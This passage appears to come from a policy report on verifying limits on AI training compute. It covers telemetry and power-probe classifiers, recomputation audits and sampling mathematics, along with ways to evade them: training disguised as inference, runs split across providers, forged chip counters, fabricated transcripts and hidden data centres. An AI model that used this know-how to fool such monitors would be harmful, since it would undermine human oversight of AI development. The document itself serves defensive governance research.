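For a legal limit of 10^26 FLOP, they suggest flagging single jobs from 10^24. The 512-chip job is well below 10^24. But a cluster with 512 modern chips probably has fast enough links to exceed the bandwidth threshold, so the job would count as "potentially training" whatever its label, as would a genuine inference service on the same machines.

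The speed threshold is meant to catch customers before the total gets too high. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that anyone who stayed below it would need at least three or four years to train a frontier model, which would be out of date by then. For 10^26 FLOP over three years, that is:

10^26 FLOP / (3 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP per second

This is the peak speed of about 1,100 of the chips in the example, or the actual speed of about 2,600 at 40% utilisation. Any company that runs a popular chatbot on that many chips could face an inspection. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because only a few companies can afford to train frontier models. But many more companies can rent a few thousand chips.

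### What detection depends on

A provider could reduce these false alarms by reliably distinguishing training from inference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* treats this as the assumption behind the whole defence, which fails if customers can disguise training as something else. Seferis and Fist reply that a disguise can only add activity. A customer can send fake internet traffic to make training look like inference, but can't reduce the computing that the training needs. This is true of total computing, so a method based only on size is hard to fool. However, it also flags large inference services, which the provider then needs a good classifier or an inspection to clear.

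The method also has to recognise the same customer at different providers. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers are capable of hosting such runs, and that these providers verify their customers' identities and report large jobs to each other or to a central body. The providers could use ID numbers instead of names to protect privacy. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* suggests that a government scheme for sharing information could stop customers from hiding a run by using several providers.

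No such scheme appears in the rules above. Even if governments create one, a developer could hide its identity by renting chips through several companies that seem unrelated. The method adds up jobs for each customer, so it would produce several small totals instead of one large one. The 2024 cloud proposal would have helped by requiring providers to identify anyone who controlled a foreign customer or owned at least 25% of it.

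Data traffic could link some of these accounts. In ordinary training, groups of chips exchange enormous amounts of data after every step to correct the weights. Newer methods let each group work alone for many steps and then compress what it sends. Kryć, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that such methods increase the risk of splitting. Seferis and Fist expect that the traffic would remain visible even after a thousandfold reduction, and that its regular timing would make it recognizable. They identify one exception, when the parts of a run can train almost independently.

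Earlier published tests involved models with at most a billion weights. Rahman cites a more recent model, Covenant-72B, whose developers compressed the traffic by a factor of 146 with almost no loss of quality. He then simulates a developer who spreads a run over many small sites, each with no more computing power than 16 H100 chips and an ordinary 100-megabit-per-second internet connection. Such a connection can carry about 1 terabyte a day. A provider could measure this traffic, but many customers move as much data for legitimate reasons.

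The simulation gives these minimum hardware costs for runs of up to two years:

| Threshold | Number of sites | Hardware cost | Ordinary training run of equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP (California) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The last column matters most for judging the danger. Small sites can't hold a large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one for too long, which wastes much of the computing. A developer who spends $3.8 billion to secretly exceed California's threshold gets a model about as good as one trained openly with a fifth of the computing. Evading the EU's threshold costs much less. These estimates are extrapolated from smaller experiments, and better methods would reduce the waste.

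In this scenario, the developer owns the chips, so no cloud provider can add up the jobs. Rahman recommends registering clusters by their total memory as well as their speed, tracking chip sales, examining company accounts and encouraging whistleblowers.

Several leading AI companies own their data centres or have close financial ties to a cloud provider. Heim and colleagues warn that in these cases the developer and the provider have unusually strong reasons to cooperate on false reports, because both profit from faster progress. They suggest outside scrutiny, including direct inspections, since the company that declares a run may also control the records that could disprove its declaration.

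## Checking a training or inference label against hardware readings

Once a job is running, its operator can check an "inference" label against hardware readings. Several 2026 studies measure how well this could work.

### How training differs physically from inference

In training, the backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, which runs the model on its input. Training therefore needs roughly three times as much energy per token as inference. Rahman and Tajdari argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that nobody can remove this difference without giving up the training.

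An operator can't use the factor of three directly, because it doesn't normally know how many tokens a job has processed. A chip that trains a model on one million tokens an hour does about as much arithmetic as one that runs inference with the same model on three million. How the work varies over time is more useful evidence.

Training repeats a cycle of forward pass, backward pass and weight update. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so it draws less power than the two passes. When many chips train together, they also exchange results at every step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this as a cycle of about one second, with power dropping by around 30% during the exchange.

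During inference, the chip first processes the prompt, which keeps its arithmetic units busy, and then generates the answer token by token, which depends more on memory speed. Requests arrive irregularly, so activity on a busy service usually has no regular pattern.

Inference looks most like training while the model is processing the prompt. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 configurations of inference and similar work, and 101 had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range for training. Many honest jobs would therefore look like training in a single snapshot of how hard the chip is working.

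Reinforcement learning is even harder to distinguish from inference because it spends most of its time generating outputs, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports. If some chips generate the outputs and others update the weights, readings from the first group will show only inference, even though the whole job is training. The operator has to monitor both groups and know that they belong to the same job.

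### Nine counters, read once a second

Rahman and Tajdari used nine counters that NVIDIA chips already provide. The counters measure how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the host computer. Reading them once a second doesn't noticeably slow the job, and it doesn't expose the customer's code, data or weights.

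The researchers made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's data-centre B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Nearly half of the training runs were disguised.

The classifier is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. Its inputs are 166 statistics calculated from short windows of readings, including average power and how regularly power rises and falls. In the version meant for use, one forest separates AI from other work, and a second separates training from inference. The second forest gets no absolute levels of power or memory, so it can't learn which power levels went with training on particular chips.

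The classifier was right 98.2% of the time with 30-second windows. It identified 98.9% of training windows (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others (its false-positive rate). It was almost as accurate with five-second windows. A classifier developed on eight of the GPU models recognised undisguised work on the ninth more than 99% of the time, so an operator might not need to develop a new classifier for every new chip.

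These are strong results, but the tests left out some of the honestly labeled jobs that are hardest to classify, including inference services with many simultaneous users, which is how most commercial chatbots run. The tests also used at most eight chips in one machine, whereas the 512-chip job would need 64 such machines.

### Training in disguise

Rahman and Tajdari then tried to defeat their own classifier over five rounds. In each round they disguised training jobs as other work, measured how many the classifier caught, and retrained it on the results. In the last round, the attacker could also inspect the classifier's inner workings. The table shows the range of detection rates across the disguises in each round.

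| Round | Caught by the classifier from the round before | Caught after retraining on other disguises, but not this one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | 71–100% | 100% |
| 5, attacker can inspect the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it caught every case. For disguises it had never seen, the average was 95.2% across the first four rounds and 92.2% across all five.

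The middle column is closer to what an operator would face when a new kind of disguise first appears. Someone who steals a copy of the classifier can use it before anyone retrains it, and in that case one disguise in the last round escaped detection 94% of the time. Rahman and Tajdari call this a disaster scenario, and it is a good reason to keep the classifier secret and replace it regularly.

Training on several chips was harder to hide because exchanging data between chips leaves additional traces. After retraining, the classifier detected at least 99.6% of multi-chip training, even when it was disguised in unfamiliar ways. This is encouraging because the runs that governments care about most use thousands of chips.

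### Protecting the readings from forgery

All these results assume that the readings are genuine. The owner of the chips, unlike a cloud customer, controls the machine that reports the counters, and an international agreement would have to check the owner's declarations. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, warn that anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a chip's counters.

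Rahman and Tajdari's result therefore depends on three hardware protections:

1. **A tamper-resistant way to read the counters.** The monitoring software has to get its values from a source that the owner can't alter.
2. **Signed readings.** The chip signs them with a key held in hardware. Each set also needs a fresh random value, so the owner can't replay old readings from a permitted job.
3. **Secure start-up of the monitor.** Attestation shows that the monitoring software and the classifier are the approved versions. Otherwise the owner could install a classifier that labels everything "inference".

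In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham write that tamper-resistant read paths and attested monitoring firmware don't exist yet. Some chips have a sealed mode that can attest to the software they run, but as of April 2026 Ansari considered it better suited to checking a single chip than a whole training run.

Monfared and colleagues look for a method that doesn't need trusted counters. A verifier sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer, which comes late if the chip is busy with something else. This can reveal that a supposedly idle chip is working, but not whether it is training a model. The puzzles also use power and chip time.

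A second source of readings makes forgery harder. On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's power counter with a smart plug at the wall. During ordinary AI and scientific jobs, the rest of the computer drew 68 to 80 watts. During some of the disguised jobs it drew 180 to 230 watts, because the disguise kept the main processor busy. The chip's own counters didn't register the extra work.

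### A probe on the power cable

An auditor can also measure the chip from outside. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200. The probe senses the current's magnetic field, so its readings don't pass through any software the chip's owner controls.

Researchers recorded 17 open-weight models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, during inference and three kinds of training, along with 25 non-AI workloads. This produced 930 five-second recordings at about 10 million samples per second. A two-stage random forest correctly sorted 97% of them into training, inference and non-AI work, even though it was fitted without recordings of the model being tested. The weight update was the clearest sign of training. Cutting the sampling rate by a factor of 256 reduced accuracy only to about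 95%, so a much simpler sensor might be good enough.

Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. A classifier given examples of three disguises caught at least 99% of the recordings of the fourth, except when the fourth was the hardest to detect, where it caught between 48% and 88%. Adding a rule that checks for the weight update raised this to at least 98%.

The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, had expected a government could evade such readings by making training about 20% slower, which they thought it could tolerate. The measured slowdowns are larger, but a government determined to hide a run might still accept them.

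To use the probe, the auditor needs physical access to the machines, and the probe needs protection from tampering. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests tamper-evident packaging and comparing power readings with those from the building's cooling and electrical equipment.

Training a classifier to catch more disguises can increase false alarms. Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published data and tried them on his own recordings from an H200. The version trained with examples of disguises caught all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it also labelled every window of honest prompt reading as training. The version trained without those examples flagged only 2.4% of the prompt reading but completely missed one of the three hidden runs. Kimpson used different recording equipment, so this isn't a fair test of the originals,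 but it does show how badly a classifier can misjudge honest work that differs from its examples.

### When most labels are true

False alarms matter because most jobs labelled "inference" probably are inference. Suppose 1,000 jobs carry the label and 10 of them are really training. Rahman and Tajdari's published rates apply to 30-second windows, but suppose for now that they apply to whole jobs:

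Training jobs flagged: 10 × 0.989 ≈ 10

Honest jobs flagged: 990 × 0.0306 ≈ 30

The check flags about 40 jobs, of which about 10 have false labels. It catches nearly all the hidden training, yet three out of four flagged customers have told the truth. The result depends heavily on how common false labels are:

| Among 1,000 jobs labelled "inference" | Training jobs flagged | Honest jobs flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
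|---|---|---|---|
| 100 are training | 99 | 28 | 78% |
| 10 are training | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| 1 is training | 1 | 31 | 3% |
| 10 are training, in a disguise that the check catches 43% of the time | 4 | 30 | 12% |

If the operator automatically killed every flagged job in the second row, it would shut down 30 honest services to stop 10 training runs, so a flag is a good reason to ask questions but not enough for a penalty. Requiring a higher score before flagging a job would reduce false alarms but miss more training runs.

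Treating the rates as per-job rates is a simplification. A 72-hour job contains 8,640 windows of 30 seconds. With a false-positive rate of 3.06%, a correctly labeled job would be wrongly flagged about 264 times on average, so an operator that reacted to any single flag would stop practically every long job. It is better to combine the evidence from all the windows. If errors were random, an operator could easily distinguish a job with 3% of its windows flagged from one with 99%. But the errors may not be random, because an unusual inference service could look like training all day.

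In their study of data-centre power, Kimpson and colleagues simulate a meter that measures a whole facility, and look for the regular rhythm of training in five-minute windows. Each window has a 1% chance of a false alarm. Their test combines evidence from successive windows and raises an alarm only when the total is strong enough. It raised 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, and detected 87% of day-long runs that used the most effective disguise they found. In small experiments, that disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to train a model equally well.

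With those rates, the check on the 1,000 jobs would produce one or two false alarms and catch about nine of the ten training jobs. But the data are simulated, using the researchers' own model of inference. At a real facility, false alarms could persist for weeks, for example when bulk inference jobs repeat the same steps in a regular cycle.

### Matching a job to its declaration

Scher and Thiergart suggest checking that a job looks like the work its owner declared, instead of using a classifier that has to recognise training however it is disguised. An inspector gets temporary access to the code and records the chip's readings while the chip runs approved work. After that, the inspector no longer needs to see the code, but later readings have to stay close to the recorded ones.

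Kimpson tested this with 23.4 hours of current readings from one H200. The reference covered prompt reading, answer generation and idling, but included no examples of training. The check still flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, including those disguised in five different ways. In a separate test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

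The weak point of this check is the reference recording. If the recording leaves out some kind of declared work, that work usually sets off alarms later, so inspectors will notice the mistake. But if the owner secretly trains a model during the recording, training can become part of the monitor's baseline and raise no alarm. Inspectors therefore have to supervise the recording, and later run known training on the chip to check that the alarm still works. They should also spread the recording over several days. In one of Kimpson's tests, a monitor using a short reference from a single day wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

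Kimpson used one small model on one chip. A company with a few standard services might be able to provide a reference recording for each one. A cloud provider whose customers constantly bring new code would find this much harder, because each new kind of work needs its own recording.

An alarm from Kimpson's monitor indicates undeclared work, which is not necessarily training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. It also flagged a run that calculated weight updates but discarded them all, so nothing was trained.

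Power readings are weaker evidence of how much computing took place. The energy per operation depends on the number format and the data, so the same energy can correspond to very different amounts of computing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* reports experiments on NVIDIA A100 chips in which a declared job concealed extra operations equal to 41% of the machine's capacity, while its total energy stayed within the range for an honest job. For a rule about size, an operator should therefore rely on the ceiling calculated from chips and hours rather than an estimate from power readings.

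### What the operator can do with a flag

An accurate flag still shows only the type of computation, not its purpose. Harmful inference passes the check, because its label is true.

The readings also come too late to screen a job before it starts, but this delay matters less for training. The 512-chip job performs about 6 × 10^19 FLOP in its first five minutes, or roughly 0.1% of its total, so an operator that stops it at that point prevents almost all of the training. A single tool call by an agent, however, may delete a file or send a payment before anyone has five seconds of readings.

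Stopping the job is also disruptive if the flag is wrong. A training run can usually save its progress and resume later, but even a short pause in a live inference service is an outage for its users. The operator should therefore ask the customer for an explanation first, unless the evidence is already strong or the possible harm is too serious to wait.

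## Claims checked afterwards by sampling and recomputation

An operator can ask a customer to explain a flagged job, but rival states that had agreed to limit AI training would have little reason to believe each other's explanations. Researchers have therefore designed systems in which the prover, the party that has to show it kept the rules, stores evidence of its computing. The verifier, which could be a rival state or an international inspectorate, later checks a sample of that evidence by recomputing it. These systems are meant to deter false labels by making them too risky, but they don't stop a job before it runs.

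### Replaying a training run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out the basic scheme, named after a large language model from 2022:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip pauses it and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The chip records a hash of the copy, and the prover keeps the copy itself. If the moments were predictable, the prover could swap in harmless weights just before each one.
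2. The prover keeps a training transcript, which contains the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints (full copies of the weights) from along the way.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips for tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the prover has to supply a transcript that leads to those weights.
4. On a small, isolated cluster that both sides trust, the verifier reruns a few stretches of the transcript.

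If a stretch starts at checkpoint Wᵢ and covers k training steps, the rerun produces its own version of the next checkpoint, W′ᵢ₊ₖ. The verifier accepts the stretch if the two versions are close enough:

‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − W′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε

The tolerance ε allows for small rounding differences. The prover hands over hashes of the transcript before the verifier chooses which segments to check, so it can't edit a segment after learning that it was chosen.

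This scheme could expose the 512-chip job with the false "inference" label. Shavit's examples use an average of one snapshot per chip every ten days, which would give about 154 snapshots over the job's 72 hours. Every snapshot from a real inference service would match part of the declared model, but snapshots from the fine-tuning job would soon stop matching, unless the job trained only a small adapter and the chip's software didn't check the part of memory that holds the adapter. Shavit recognises that finding the weights in memory is a problem in itself.

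The number of inspections needed depends on how many chips the prover owns. Suppose it has 100,000 H100s and secretly uses 314 of them for a year, enough for about 10^25 FLOP at full speed. In any 30 days, 95% of those 314 chips save at least one snapshot. A random inspection therefore has about a 0.3% chance of finding incriminating evidence, and 771 inspections over the year have a 90% chance of finding some. For a future world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast, Shavit estimates 232,000 inspections a year. That would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

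These figures apply only to runs that reach twice the limit. A snapshot taken before a run crosses the limit can't prove a violation, because the prover might have stopped in time.

The prover could also invent a transcript. The simplest way is to claim that a snapshot contains the random weights from before training. The verifier can prevent this by requiring every run to draw its starting weights from a known random-number generator. Shavit left the general problem of fake transcripts unsolved.

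### Recording the traffic instead of the chip

Shavit's scheme needs chips that reliably report on their owner, and rival states may not trust any such chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting the evidence where a data centre connects to the outside world, with network taps that capture everything passing through. A full system built on this idea would work as follows:

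1. Inspectors make sure that a group of AI servers, perhaps with a few hundred chips, can communicate only through tapped links.
2. The taps hash all the traffic and send the verifier only the hashes. The prover stores the traffic. It also receives a copy of whatever the taps send and repeats the calculation, to make sure that they leak nothing else.
3. The verifier picks some of the hashes at random and sends its choices over a one-way link into a sealed audit room at the prover's site.
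4. The prover loads the matching traffic into the room. Equipment there checks it against the hashes, pieces together the requests and answers, and recomputes them.
5. Only a short result in an agreed format leaves the room, such as "pass" or "fail".

Both sides bring their own computers to the audit room, and the results have to agree. Each side reruns the model on a fast but untrusted machine that doesn't see the prover's claimed answer, so it can't copy it. A separate, much simpler device then compares the recomputed answer with the claimed one.

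Training is harder to capture than inference because the important traffic flows between the chips. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in 10 seconds, and links between individual chips can be ten times faster, so the taps would have to keep random samples. The problem of working out from those samples whether a cluster ran only the declared code is still unsolved.

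### The manifest

The contents of traffic can't be read from its hash, and a hashed stretch might contain half of one request and the start of another. The prover therefore also supplies a manifest, a list that matches stretches of traffic to workloads. For example, an entry might match the traffic between two given times to a particular model's answer to a particular request.

The manifest is another declaration, so the system's security can't depend on it. If the verifier looked only at traffic labelled "training", the prover could hide a training run by calling it something else or leaving it out. The verifier must be able to challenge any stretch of traffic, whatever its label, and the equipment in the audit room must check the label against the contents.

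An untrusted label still helps the verifier decide what to audit. The verifier can use a manifest to request 50 answers from a particular model, or to look harder at unusual kinds of work. Without a manifest, it would have to request long stretches of traffic to be sure of getting complete files.

The label also commits the prover to a claim that an audit can disprove. Suppose the 512-chip job also serves the model it fine-tunes, while its manifest attributes the answers to the original model. A gate at the exit like Das's can't detect this, but auditors who run the original weights on the same requests get different text from the job's answers.

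A prover could also declare its real inference accurately and just omit the training. To find omissions, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes compute accounting, which compares the work that the prover declared with the time its chips were available:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation)

The 512-chip job took 36,864 chip-hours. If the declared answers needed 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, and such a service can reach 40% of peak speed, they account for only about 18,000 chip-hours. The prover has to explain the rest. It could say that its software was inefficient, which would often be true, since utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%. It could also declare the same work twice, so auditors need to look for duplicates.

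### The chance of catching a false declaration

Nobody could afford to recompute everything. Suppose the prover makes k false declarations, the verifier audits a random share q of all declarations, and an audit of a false one exposes it with probability d. The verifier then catches any particular false declaration with probability qd and misses it with probability 1 − qd. If the outcomes are independent, it misses all k with probability (1 − qd)^k, so its chance of catching at least one is:

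P = 1 − (1 − qd)^k

With 1% of declarations audited, this gives:

| False declarations | Every audit succeeds (d = 1) | Half succeed (d = 0.5) | One in ten succeeds (d = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% | 26% |

Sampling is more likely to catch a prover that has to lie repeatedly than one that needs to lie only once. If the verifier audits 1% of declarations and the 512-chip job counts as a single declaration, the job has a 99% chance of escaping detection. The verifier can improve its odds by requiring a separate declaration for each five-minute interval. A 72-hour job has 864 of these, and if an audit of any one would expose the training, auditing 1% of them catches the job with a probability of 99.98%.

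The assumption of independence is the weak point in this calculation, because a disguise that fools the auditors once will probably fool them every time. If a disguise has a 30% chance of defeating the method altogether, the verifier has at most a 70% chance of catching the prover, however many intervals it audits.

Sampling scales well. If 3,000 random audits find nothing wrong, and each would have exposed a false declaration, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of declarations are false. The same number of audits is enough for a small company or a whole country. But a service that handles 10 billion requests a day could have falsely declared almost 10 million of them.

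### When the risk deters cheating

Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", a prover that cheats only if it can still appear to comply. Such a prover doesn't have to face certain detection. If G is what it expects to gain by cheating and L is what it loses if the verifier catches it, cheating doesn't pay when:

P × L > G

To deter a false report, the penalty has to be more than 100 times the gain if the chance of detection is 1%, but only slightly larger than the gain if the chance is 95%. In the abandoned US cloud proposal, the maximum civil penalty was twice the value of the contract. If a false report gained a company the contract's full value, that penalty would deter it only if the chance of detection was above 50%. With 1% of declarations audited and perfect audits, a company would have to make 69 false declarations before the chance of catching at least one passed 50%.

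No court can reliably fine a state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists alternatives, including sanctions, export controls, and the other parties abandoning the limits too. A government that expected a decisive military advantage from a secret model might accept any of these. Detection may also come too late, because by then the prover can have the finished weights and any number of copies. Weekly audits of recent work at least give the other parties a chance to react while a long run is still under way.

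Deterrence also depends on what happens when an honest prover fails an audit. A memory fault or a bug in the auditors' own software can cause a mismatch. The agreement will collapse under false accusations if the verifier treats every mismatch as cheating, but if it accepts "hardware fault" as an excuse, provers who cheat will use it too.

Repeating the calculation settles many of these cases, because a random fault seldom recurs in the same way, while a wrong model gives the wrong answer each time. For the others, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests escalating gradually. The verifier would first request clarification, then investigate, then demand more intrusive checks in a narrow area, and only then call for a temporary shutdown of the cluster or a partial penalty. The parties would need to agree on these steps in advance.

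### Why an honest rerun may not match

When a recomputed result doesn't match an honest claim, the most common cause is rounding. Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 is 1,000, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 after each addition. But 1,000 + (4 + 4) is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests it handles at once.

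A tiny difference in the computation can make a language model choose a different word, which changes the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the same model received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it always chose the most likely next token.

Their solution is to measure how large the differences are. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the software then adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest. If the provider and the verifier use the same seed for the random numbers, the noise is identical, and they should nearly always pick the same token. In the experiments they agreed more than 98% of the time. When they disagree, the verifier calculates how far the provider's token fell short:

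δ = (score + noise of the verifier's token) − (score + noise of the provider's token)

Rounding produces small gaps, while a different model or setting produces larger or more frequent ones. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares that average with those from machines that ran the claimed model and settings.

Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, and set the threshold so that at most 1% of honest batches would fail. With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly separated honest answers from those of a model that the provider had secretly compressed to 4 bits per weight. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The smallest changes remained hard to detect in the largest model when the verifier used a different type of GPU. One honest setup with different software produced gaps as large as those from an error that the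 test was supposed to catch.

A fine-tuned model should be easy to detect if the training noticeably changed its answers, but a very lightly fine-tuned model might still produce nearly all the same tokens.

The test requires no extra work from the provider. The verifier can process a finished answer in one pass instead of generating it token by token, which is typically three to five times faster. Rechecking 1% of a service's answers therefore takes roughly 0.2% to 0.3% of the computing used to generate all of them.

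### Exact recomputation of inference

A prover could exploit any tolerance, for example by choosing between two almost equally likely tokens to smuggle out a hidden message. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tries to remove the tolerance. Repeated runs of widely used, unmodified inference software agreed to the last bit, provided that the type of GPU, the software versions, the number format, the way the model was divided between chips and the batch size (the number of requests a chip processes together) stayed the same. Different physical cards of the same type gave the same results.

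Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the prover would have to log one extra whole number each time the model runs. The only source of true randomness Cankaya found was a type of addition in which parallel parts of the chip update the same number in an unpredictable order. Only certain compressed models used it, and a different software setting avoided it.

With this information, an audit can simply pass or fail. Rounding errors can also expose undeclared work. If a prover declares a batch of 8 but adds a ninth request, the errors in the first eight may change. They don't always change, because some neighbouring batch sizes produce identical results. When the chips were reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, the batch size made no difference, so the rounding errors couldn't reveal extra requests.

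The verifier doesn't necessarily need the same type of chip, even though outputs can differ between types. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that its outputs always matched on GPUs of the same type but never between an A100 and an H100. Cankaya's program reproduces the rounding of four NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor, and it correctly predicted a full pass through a model with 4 billion weights. Such emulation is so slow that it suits only tiny samples. An expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times.

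Another option is to change the software so that every chip adds numbers in the same order. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results from A100, L40S and H100 chips for one of the main types of calculation in a model. The prover would have to run that software all the time. According to Cankaya, an earlier program that made results independent of batch size reduced a service's speed by about 20%, although DeepSeek reports very little loss with its newer version.

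Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data, could eventually replace the audit room. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, one machine could produce about 108 proofs a day. If all of them were valid, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 2.7% of that day's declarations were false. The system is fast enough to check a small sample, but far too slow to check every answer.

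### Recomputing training

Training poses a problem that inference doesn't. *SciCheck* (2026) points out that two honest runs with different random starting weights end with different weights, both valid, so a verifier can't test a claim by training its own model and comparing. It can instead rerun short stretches from a known checkpoint with known data, as Shavit proposed. The results match the original run apart from rounding differences.

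Forcing an exact match is harder for training than for inference. *OVIG* (2026) describes it as difficult in training software that developers have optimised for speed. Each training step also builds on the last, so small errors accumulate, and *Hawkeye* (2026) warns that they can leave an honest rerun with different weights. The verifier therefore has to rerun only short stretches of training and allow some tolerance. In experiments that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites, the random variation was small compared with the signs of cheating.

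A matching rerun isn't enough by itself. The verifier needs to know both that the declared code produces the declared weights and that the prover couldn't have produced the same record in another way. For example, the prover could hide the final weights inside the "training data" and write code that copies them into the model. The rerun would match, although no training of the declared kind took place. The prover could also join records from two different runs. Only the step at the join would be wrong, and random sampling would probably miss it.

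*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists several defences against these attacks. The verifier can require the training data to be in random order, which defeats any attack that relies on a carefully chosen sequence. It can also test whether each checkpoint has memorised some of the data it was just trained on, as a real one should, and inspect the code for unusual steps. Researchers have tested these defences only to a limited extent. Random ordering also isn't possible in reinforcement learning when the model produces its own training data during training, a method that now matters a great deal in AI development.

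The evidence for recomputation is therefore much stronger for inference than for training, although most proposed agreements are mainly about training. Inference checks could still help a verifier, because a secretly trained model is hard to use openly if the prover must declare the training history of every model it serves at scale.

### How feasible such agreements are

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that states could eventually check each other's large-scale computing through six largely independent methods. Three rely on technology (security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors combined with recomputation) and three on people (whistleblowers, interviews and spies). It predicts that states will be able to evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. The methods that rely on people need less preparation, but nobody knows how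 well they would work against a state that chose its staff carefully.

Scher and Thiergart think verification is probably feasible for many agreements, even at short notice, if governments want it badly enough. They call the trusted computers needed to rerun workloads "a tall order", and expect most of the technical methods to take years to develop. Physical access can often make up for missing technology. For example, inspectors who can enter a data centre, count the chips and install cameras don't need chips that can prove their location.

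They also favour a physical limit that makes a false label less useful. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips but only a slow connection to anything outside the group. Text can pass through the slow link, so inference still works, but the chips can't efficiently join a large training run. A group could still fine-tune a model by itself. In 72 hours, 128 chips of the kind in the example would perform about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP at 40% utilisation, far below any current threshold for general-purpose models.

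The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) requires owners to switch off chips that nobody can check well enough, and inspectors to keep confirming that the chips stay off. This applies the fail-safe default to whole data centres. It avoids relying on unproven technology, but it would be very expensive for the owner, and a government would have to agree to it in advance.

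### Facilities that nobody declares

All of these audits start from a list of known chips. A prover with a secret data centre doesn't need to falsify a manifest, because the taps never record its traffic.

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers a secret training run on about 20,000 H100s, which would draw an average of 32 megawatts, as much as 26,000 homes. Satellites can easily find sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, but the prover could divide the chips among smaller sites inside ordinary buildings that already use a lot of power. At the same power per chip, the prover would need ten sites of 2,048 chips, each drawing about 3.3 megawatts, or 1,250 sites of 16 chips, each drawing about 26 kilowatts.

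Smaller sites are harder to recognise, but there are more of them to find. Suppose the 1,250 small sites are among a million buildings with suitable power supplies. If inspectors always recognise the chips when they enter the right building, about 2,400 random inspections would give a 95% chance of finding at least one site. If the ten large sites are among 10,000 factories and other heavy power users, it would take about 3,000 inspections. Either number of inspections is manageable over the two years the study allows, after which secret computing has lost much of its value. Getting permission to enter thousands of private buildings may be harder than paying for the inspections.

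*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could hide a training run using the equivalent of 100,000 H100s under the sea, but only under demanding conditions, mainly because large runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance. Such a site would be easiest to detect during construction, because few companies make suitable pressure vessels, and the ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions.

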